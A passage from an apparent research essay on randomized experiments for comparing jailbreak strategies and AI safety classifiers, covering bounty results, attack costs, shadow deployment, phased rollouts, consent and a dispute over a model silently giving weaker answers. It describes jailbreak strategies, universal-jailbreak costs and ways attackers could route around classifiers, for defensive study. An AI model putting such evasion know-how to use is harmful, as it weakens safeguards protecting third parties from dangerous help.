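The first assumption is probably the most fragile. It fails if the instructions for A contain better tips, or if people who get B are disappointed and try less hard. It can also fail when people mix strategies. Someone in the A group might spend half an hour on role-play and then succeed with obfuscation. If the lab records that person as using B, but the role-play helped, the ratio will be too large. The lab should decide before the experiment what counts as using a strategy, such as using it in at least the first ten attempts.

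Errors in labelling strategies can also inflate the estimated effect among compliers. If the lab mislabels 10% of the people who used A and 10% of those who used B, the measured difference in uptake falls from 60 percentage points to 48, and the estimated effect rises from 10 points to 12.5. Low uptake also makes the estimate less precise. When assignment raises uptake by 60 points, a five-point margin of error for the effect of assignment becomes more than eight points for the effect among compliers.

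A lab should report both effects. Estimating the effect of assignment doesn't require the first three assumptions, but the result depends on how closely the testers followed instructions. The effect among compliers is closer to the effect of the strategy itself, but it applies only to people who follow instructions. Weidinger and colleagues warn that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise under fixed instructions, so the best attackers could be the least likely to comply.

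### Problems that experimenters report

Researchers who study how AI affects human performance have already run into many of the practical problems. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues conducted 16 interviews with experts, who discussed 16 studies, 15 of them randomized. Most of the studies compared people with and without access to an AI system. Seven looked at whether AI could help with serious misuse.

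Models can change during a study. An expert preparing a cybersecurity experiment noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun refusing more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. Such a change biases the comparison between groups if they use different versions. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison can stay fair, but it covers two versions of the model.

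Running the groups at different times creates a similar risk. In the second experiment of *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, the control group took part in November and December 2024 and the treatment group in February and March 2025. Anything else that changed over the winter could have affected the comparison. A lab should run all its strategies at the same time.

The experts want developers to keep model versions fixed during a study and to label every version clearly. A lab that tests its own model can do this more easily than outside researchers. The lab also needs to freeze the classifiers and system prompt.

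Another problem was participants' uneven skill with AI. One expert expected a complete novice to get little benefit from an AI system but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. The experts suggested selecting participants by skill, blocking on experience, giving everyone introductory training, or adjusting for skill afterwards. Training makes the groups more alike, but the results then describe trained attackers. A lab worried about ordinary users might prefer to block on skill and leave its testers untrained.

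Another concern was interference, which Paskov and colleagues divide into spillovers, where participants share what they have learned, and contamination, where people in the control group gain access to the AI tools. One expert pointed out that patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug unless the researchers provide it, while people in an AI study can often find an AI tool on another website. In an attack experiment, a tester might post a working role-play prompt in a group chat, and testers assigned to obfuscation might copy it.

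The experts proposed separating the groups, staggering their schedules, and restricting what participants' computers can access. They also suggested an amnesty after the study, so that people could admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. These admissions could help measure uptake. But some of the experts would use monitoring or confessions to exclude rule-breakers from the data, which can cause the same bias as dropping testers who drift. It would be safer to keep the rule-breakers in the data and calculate the effect among compliers.

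If testers work in teams or know each other, the lab can assign a strategy to each team instead of each person. This prevents strategies from mixing within a team but makes the experiment less precise. If teammates' results have a correlation of 0.2, then 100 testers in teams of five provide about as much information as 56 independent testers.

Testers also know which strategy they are using, and they may try harder if they expect it to work. Hiding the strategy from the people who score the answers doesn't solve this. Before testers start, the lab could at least ask them how well they expect their strategy to do.

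### The average attack and the best one

Someone who works in security might object that a strategy's average effect on a group of hired testers matters little, because it could be a poor guide to the danger from real attackers. Real attackers look for the best attack they can find, and once one person finds it, others can copy it.

Suppose every tester who uses strategy A gets answers to three of ten dangerous questions. With strategy B, 98% of testers get no answers and 2% get all ten. A averages 3 answers per tester, compared with 0.2 for B. But an attacker who needs all ten answers will never get them with A, while if 50 testers use B, there is a 64% chance that at least one will get all ten.

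Even the best result from a group of testers can understate what other attackers can do. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that nobody in its bounty programme had found an attack that got past one of its newer classifier systems and drew fully detailed answers to every target question. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The average result among bounty participants would have been even less informative about what those experts could do.

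This is a serious objection to relying on averages, but not a good reason to abandon experiments. A single working attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but it doesn't show whether the cause was the attack's strategy, the attacker's skill, an easy topic or persistence. A developer needs to know the cause to fix more than that one attack. Researchers can also use random assignment to estimate things other than an overall average.

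Researchers can estimate the effect separately for each skill level. If A beats B by two points among novices and 15 points among experts, the average in a group that is 80% novices is about five points. A lab that mainly fears experts should use the 15-point estimate and recruit enough experts to measure it well.

Another option is to compare the best results that attackers can get within a fixed budget of time or money. *Don't Listen To Me* scores each participant's best result for this reason, since a real attacker benefits most from the most detailed answer. A lab can do the same for groups of people. If N testers use a strategy independently and s of them succeed, the chance that a random group of k of them includes at least one success is:

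1 − C(N − s, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from N. Suppose 40 testers use each strategy for ten hours, and four succeed with A and two with B. The average success rates are 10% and 5%, and the chances that a group of ten testers has at least one success are 70% and 44%. These figures depend on very few people, so they are much less certain than they look, and they can't show what a thousand attackers would find.

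Anthropic's published effort-based measures for its classifiers face the same difficulty. Anthropic counted serious failures, meaning attacks that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against an older system and two in 226,000 against a newer one that judged each answer together with the request. The newer system's failure rate was less than half the older one's, but if the two had been equally robust, the newer one would still have had about a 25% chance of doing at least this well.

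Anthropic also reports how long testers took to find attacks that got answers to all eight questions. Testers found four against the older system, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates, and one against the newer system, after 100 hours. These figures exclude time spent by testers who found nothing, so they underestimate the total effort behind each discovery. A better comparison would be the share of testers who succeed against each system within, say, 50 hours.

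For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the nonprofit research group FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. It defined a universal jailbreak as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, finding one cost less than $300 per model. Finding an attack that worked on Grok in every domain tested cost $58. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

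An automated toolkit produced the attacks, so the comparison isn't affected by different people choosing to attack different models. But it compares safeguards and doesn't show which strategy caused the failures. FAR.AI also presents the results as a minimum test, because a model that survived these attacks could still fail against others.

The cost of finding the first working attack can differ a lot from the average cost. If a lab spends $10,000 and finds 100 working attacks, the average is $100 each. But if all 100 are small variations on one idea, an attacker has to find that idea first, which could cost much more than $100. The technical paper *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore also estimates the cost of finding just one.

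Scoring errors can also affect these costs. In a sample of answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the automated judge missed 21 of the 85 that people considered successes, so the model may be even cheaper to break than it appears. People found no successes in the samples from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which is encouraging but means that nobody could measure how often the judge would miss a success against those models.

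Cost also depends on who is attacking. FAR.AI based its headline figures on a low-effort attacker, and for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. To compare strategies by cost, a lab could randomly assign testers to groups, give each group the same budget and one strategy, and record how much it had spent when it first broke the model. The lab should do this separately for novices and experts, because the cheapest strategy may differ between them.

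## How a lab could run a randomized safety experiment

Suppose attackers in a lab's log succeeded in 30% of attempts with strategy A and 25% with strategy B. The safety team plans to spend a month retraining its model against A, but first wants to know whether A would still succeed more often if similar people used both strategies on the same topics.

### Planning the comparison

The team first defines the estimand as the success rate if every tester used A minus the success rate if every tester used B. The team counts an answer as a success only if the answer fully provides the harmful help. Each tester makes one attempt per topic, so differences in persistence don't affect the comparison. A lab that worries more about persistent attackers could instead measure success per session of up to 20 attempts.

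The topics come from the log, so the result applies to what attackers ask for. The team merges near-identical requests, removes harmless ones, and draws a random sample from the rest. It can give every topic the same chance of selection, so that the result describes the average topic, or select topics in proportion to how often they appear in the log, so that it describes the average logged attempt. The second option is probably more useful for deciding what to retrain against. Only vetted people should work on the most dangerous topics. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), hackers in its bounty programme sign a confidentiality agreement and may test only the eight biology questions the company gives them.

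Testers write their own prompts, but they need to know what each strategy involves. Ten writers each produce one short guide to strategy A and one to strategy B, so the result doesn't depend on a single writer's examples. The team then freezes the model, the classifiers, the system prompt and the judge. If a classifier needs an urgent fix during the experiment, the team should apply it to both arms at once and analyse the results from before and after the fix separately.

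The lab uses a warm-up task to sort the testers into novices and experts. Within each group, a computer randomly assigns half to strategy A and half to strategy B, then gives each person 20 topics in random order. It balances the lists so that every topic gets as many attempts with A as with B at each skill level. The scorers don't know which strategy produced each answer, and they check a sample from each arm because a judge's errors can differ between strategies.

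Before the first tester starts, the team registers a dated analysis plan that it can't alter later. In the plan, the team specifies the main comparison, the number of testers and the method for calculating the margin of error. It also commits to counting all testers under the strategy the lab assigned them, even if some switch to another. The team chooses one main comparison because if it made ten independent comparisons between equally good strategies, it would have about a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold.

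The team should also write in the plan what it will do with the result. This team decides to put A first only if A's measured advantage is at least three points and the 95% interval excludes zero. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested recording in advance what a study's results would imply about the real world. Another suggested trying out the procedure on AI agents, which can cheaply expose loopholes and badly designed tasks.

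### How many testers it takes

Researchers often choose a sample size that gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is as large as they expect. With the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of independent attempts in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

Here p_A and p_B are the two success rates. Some examples are:

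| Success rates | Attempts per arm |
|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 290 |
| 25% and 30% | 1,250 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

An attack's effect is much harder to detect when it doubles a very low success rate than when it doubles a moderate one. A lab that also wanted to randomize the safeguard would need a factorial experiment, for which Pashley and colleagues provide a similar method.

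The formula assumes independent attempts, but attempts by the same tester tend to have similar results. With 20 attempts per tester and a within-tester correlation of 0.2, the lab needs 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as many attempts as the formula gives. To distinguish 25% from 30%, it needs about 6,000 attempts per arm, from 300 testers. More attempts per tester would hardly reduce the number of testers, since the lab would need 250 per arm even if each made unlimited attempts.

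If every tester used each strategy ten times, about 100 testers would be enough in total. That assumes A's advantage is the same for everyone and nothing carries over from one strategy to the other. This team expects its testers to learn a lot from whichever strategy they try first, so it assigns each person only one.

The team also wants a result that applies beyond the topics it drew. If A's advantage varies between topics with a standard deviation of ten points, an experiment with 60 topics needs about 630 testers per arm. One with 120 topics needs about 410 per arm, so the team writes up 120 topics.

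Suppose A succeeds in 27% of attempts and B in 26%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.5 to 4.5 points, so the result doesn't meet the condition for putting A first. The five-point gap in the log lies just outside the interval. If the testers resemble the attackers in the log, at least some of that gap probably came from who chose A and what they used it for. The team still can't say the strategies are equally effective, since A could be four points better.

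### Where to run it

A lab can run safety experiments in three settings:

| Setting | Realism | Risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on a copy of the system | Lowest, because the attacks come from old logs or from a program | Very low if the answers stay inside the lab | Mostly computing and scoring |
| Paid testers in a closed environment | Higher, because people adapt, though their motives differ from real attackers' | Low, but testers may see dangerous answers | High, because of pay and recruitment |
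| Live traffic | Highest, because it includes real attackers | Depends on which safeguards the lab compares | Cheap per exchange, but finding the attacks takes a lot of review |

The experiment above needs 820 paid testers. At $40 an hour for two hours each, their pay would come to about $66,000, not counting the cost of recruiting them and scoring 16,400 answers. It makes sense to run an offline version first and drop any clearly hopeless strategies.

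Offline tests also let a lab compare a safeguard with no safeguard, because no outsider receives the answers. These tests may also be more realistic than they used to be. In an October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) compared its automated attacker with bounty hunters on the same eight questions and three generations of biology classifiers. The automated attacker matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of question and classifier, and it took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. However, its attacks may differ from the ones people would find.

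On live traffic, a lab can't tell attackers which strategy to use. It can randomize only the safeguards they face.

### Testing safeguards on live traffic

The safest live test is silent scoring, often called shadow deployment. A new classifier scores every exchange, but only the old one can block anything, so users get the same answers as before. Because both classifiers score the same exchanges, the lab can compare, without randomizing, how often each would block one.

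To learn which attacks the new classifier misses, people have to read some of the exchanges it would allow. Suppose it scores a million exchanges and would block 500. Reviewers read all 500, a random 2,000 of the 50,000 with the next-highest scores, and a random 2,000 of the rest. Each exchange they read from the middle group represents 25, so if they find four attacks, the classifier probably missed about 100 in that group. If they find no attacks in the sample from the last group, that group could still contain up to about 1,400.

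Silent scoring can't show how attackers would respond to the new classifier, because they are still adapting to the old one. The old classifier may also end a conversation before the new one has much to score.

A phased rollout can measure that response. The lab divides its accounts into ten groups and switches one group to the new safeguard each week, in random order. Within each week, it compares the accounts that have switched with those still waiting. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that researchers underuse phased rollouts, which need few extra resources because companies often release products in stages anyway. If a company chooses the order itself, perhaps starting with its most trusted customers, the comparison is much weaker.

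The lab should randomly assign safeguards to whole accounts, or to whole organizations where colleagues share methods. If it instead chose between two classifiers at random for each request, an attacker could resend a blocked prompt until it reached the other classifier. If each classifier missed 10% of attack prompts, independently of the other, 19% would eventually get through. Attackers with several accounts can still do this, so the lab should try to link those accounts before assigning safeguards.

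A phased rollout leaves some users with the old safeguard for up to nine more weeks. This delay is reasonable if the old safeguard is adequate and the new one is mainly cheaper or more precise. If the old one has a known flaw that lets through dangerous answers, everyone should get the fix at once.

A lab can also run a longer randomized test of two safeguards if it has good reason to think they are equally protective. Medical researchers call uncertainty about which of two treatments is better equipoise. For example, two classifiers might have done equally well in offline tests and against paid testers but differ in how often they block harmless questions. The lab should set a stopping rule in advance, such as ending the test if reviewers confirm that either classifier let through a seriously dangerous answer.

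### Why a lab shouldn't withhold protection

It would be wrong for a lab to switch off a safeguard against something like biological weapons for a random half of users, even though this would be the most direct way to measure how much harm the safeguard prevents. The people at risk are mostly not users, they never agreed to take part, and nobody could undo the damage.

Randomly withholding a safeguard would be a bad way to measure its effect on serious misuse, because the lab would have to allow dozens of the events the safeguard is meant to prevent. Suppose one exchange in ten million leads to serious misuse without the safeguard, and half as many do with it. To detect that difference with 80% power, the lab would need about 470 million exchanges per group, and it would expect 47 cases of serious misuse in the group without the safeguard.

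A lab can answer most of the same question with offline tests and paid testers, since both can include an unprotected copy of the model. These methods can't show how many dangerous people would try to use the model, so the lab has to estimate that in other ways.

Comparing ordinary users with those who already have access without classifiers wouldn't reliably show how classifiers affect misuse. As of February, Anthropic had exempted a few hundred users, as well as government customers and up to 10,000 people at one life-sciences company. It had vetted them or the organizations they worked for, so a low rate of misuse among them would be weak evidence of what the classifiers do for everyone else.

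A lab that is unsure how strict to be about severe harms can start with too much protection and loosen it gradually. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic. In August it introduced a retrained classifier that allows many more harmless questions. A lab that has already decided to allow such questions could first allow them for random groups of users, which would expose fewer people to a mistake than changing the rules for everyone at once.

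### Recording the odds

Whenever a lab assigns a strategy or safeguard at random, it should record the probability of each option alongside the result. This takes almost no storage and makes the log far more useful later.

If an automated attacker uses method A more often on easy topics, an analyst who knows the probability of each choice can remove the resulting bias by inverse probability weighting, without guessing why the program chose as it did. The analyst can also use the same log to estimate the results of a rule nobody has tried, such as using A only on hard topics, but only if every option the rule would choose had some chance of being selected.

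Known assignment probabilities matter even more if the lab shifts attempts towards whichever strategy is succeeding. This finds more working attacks, which helps if the aim is to fix them, but makes the comparison less precise. For example, with 2,500 independent attempts and success rates of 30% for strategy A and 25% for strategy B, an even split yields about 688 successes. Giving A 90% of the attempts yields about 738, but the power to detect the difference falls from 80% to about 40%.

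Shifting attempts between safeguards can also make them look different when they aren't. Suppose A and B work equally well, but testers improve from a 20% success rate in the first 1,000 attempts to 30% in the next 1,000. If A gets half of the first batch and 90% of the second, testers' overall success rate is 26.4% against A and 21.7% against B. Weighting each attempt by the inverse of its recorded assignment probability gives 25% for both.

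Early bad luck causes a similar problem. If a lab tries a strategy once, drops it after a failure and tries it once more after a success, a strategy that works half the time will have an average measured success rate of 37.5%. A sensible compromise is to split a fixed share of attempts evenly between the strategies throughout the experiment, use those attempts for the main comparison, and let the program allocate the rest.

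### What labs have disclosed

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes a silent test on live traffic. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, a new system scored exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A first stage that used little compute passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that used more, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal.

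Anthropic compares the new system's refusal rate with the 0.38% rate of its original classifiers. But the paper also reports rates of 0.073% for the last-generation system and 0.038% and 0.036% for two intermediate designs. The new system's clearest gain over those designs was therefore that it needed less extra computing, 3.5% as much as the last-generation system.

The evidence on robustness came from bounty hunters. They found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts against the new system, compared with five in 569,000 against the preceding intermediate design. If the new system failed at the same rate as that design, they would still have about a 48% chance of finding at most one serious failure. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty as testing went on. Anthropic argues that the choice of model makes little difference, which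 may be right, but the main text doesn't mention randomly assigning testers to systems.

A randomized experiment would also have needed a large sample. The failure rates of the last-generation system and its first successor differed by a factor of about two, and reliably distinguishing them would have taken about 2.2 million queries per arm, even if every query had been independent.

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic says that it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before deploying a significant classifier change. It also regularly sends identical test prompts to its own platform and two cloud providers to check that all three block the same content. That check doesn't need randomization, because the prompts are the same everywhere. But it evidently didn't reveal that the classifiers were off on Anthropic's contractor platforms until April.

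The report also says that Anthropic has put less emphasis on offline monitoring, which searches past traffic for successful attacks, because the results weren't actionable enough. A randomized comparison on live traffic would need similar monitoring to count the attacks that succeeded.

Anthropic runs controlled trials with people, including one that measured what its model can do without safeguards. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. Adding a third group that used the same model with its safeguards on could have shown how much of that help the safeguards block. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) mentions an internal study that came closer to this by testing how much help people got from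 a model through one jailbreak. The study added to the evidence that even successful jailbreaks can make a model much less useful.

In the October comparison, the automated attacker and the bounty hunters faced the same questions and classifiers, so differences in these can't explain the automated attacker's success. But the hunters may have had less reason to keep improving an attack once it had earned them money. In Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, people moved on to the next question as soon as they had a passing answer.

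thezvi observes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, seems to find new jailbreaks much more effectively than Anthropic's other sources do. This suggests that a lab's own testing may miss a lot, but it doesn't show whether the institute has better methods, better people or more time.

Anthropic's accounts of these tests don't suggest that it assigned users or testers to safeguards at random. The company may have run such experiments without publishing them.

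In an account of safety for models that work on long tasks, OpenAI says that improving on tests based on real incidents led to safer behaviour in production. This is plausible, but OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring and changed the model's training, so a before-and-after comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more cautious and warns that not observing failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

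### Consent and the Claude Fable 5 dispute

Users might object to being part of an experiment they never agreed to. People reacted strongly to hidden safeguards in a June 2026 dispute, although it didn't involve an experiment.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it told users that a weaker model would answer questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying Fable's abilities, and that they would see a notice each time. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) describes another safeguard, disclosed in the system card but not in the launch announcement. For requests about developing frontier language models, Anthropic would make Fable less effective without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

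The essay offers a reasonable argument for secrecy. Some automated attacks improve their prompts by checking whether a classifier has blocked them, and a hidden safeguard gives them much less feedback. But users couldn't report mistakes they didn't know about, and safety researchers couldn't tell whether they were seeing Fable's best work. After widespread criticism, Anthropic made the safeguard visible by 11 June.

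Much of the anger was about answers being made worse in secret. Silent scoring avoids this problem because it doesn't change the answers, though people may still object to reviewers reading their conversations. For other live tests, a lab should publicly describe the kinds of safeguard comparisons it runs and tell users whenever it blocks or replaces an answer. It can keep secret which group each account is in. Customers who opt out should get the standard safeguard, because a weaker one would give attackers a reason to opt out.

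This won't satisfy everyone, since few users read such announcements. That is a good reason to limit live tests to small differences between acceptable safeguards and to use paid testers, who can give proper consent, for anything else. Paid testers could also settle the factual question in the Fable dispute. A lab could tell them that blocking might be visible or hidden, randomly assign them to one or the other, and measure how many broke through within a fixed time.

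### Publication, secrecy and results that expire

Publishing which strategy works best could help attackers. A lab can reduce this risk by fixing the weakness first, then reporting results only for broad categories of strategy and leaving out the prompts. Outside reviewers can see the omitted details. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) because they could aid misuse or reveal commercial information. It showed them to an internal review team and to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

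The same approach works for commercial secrets. The reviewers behind METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark each place where their conclusions relied on evidence the public couldn't see. Readers still have to trust METR, but that is better than trusting only the company.

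A lab could also give an outside reviewer its registered plan before the experiment starts, so that it couldn't quietly drop an embarrassing result. It should also publish basic details of the method. One expert complained to Paskov and colleagues that model cards often omit whether participants had a day or a week to complete a task. Three of the 16 studies discussed in those interviews were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

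The hardest objection to answer is that the results may be out of date by the time anyone can use them. A human experiment can take months, and the lab may replace the model in the meantime. Anthropic made a similar point about its own early tests in 2025, noting that it had tested different classifiers from the ones it deployed and that it expected attackers to adapt.

A lab can reuse the topics, guides, scoring rules and analysis plan, even though the estimate itself may go out of date. It can rerun the automated part on every new model at little cost and bring back human testers when the results change. It should test the old and new models at the same time, because testers recruited six months later may be better at using AI. Detecting a five-point change in A's advantage takes about four times as many testers as detecting a five-point advantage in one model, so most labs will probably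 have to save that comparison for major releases.
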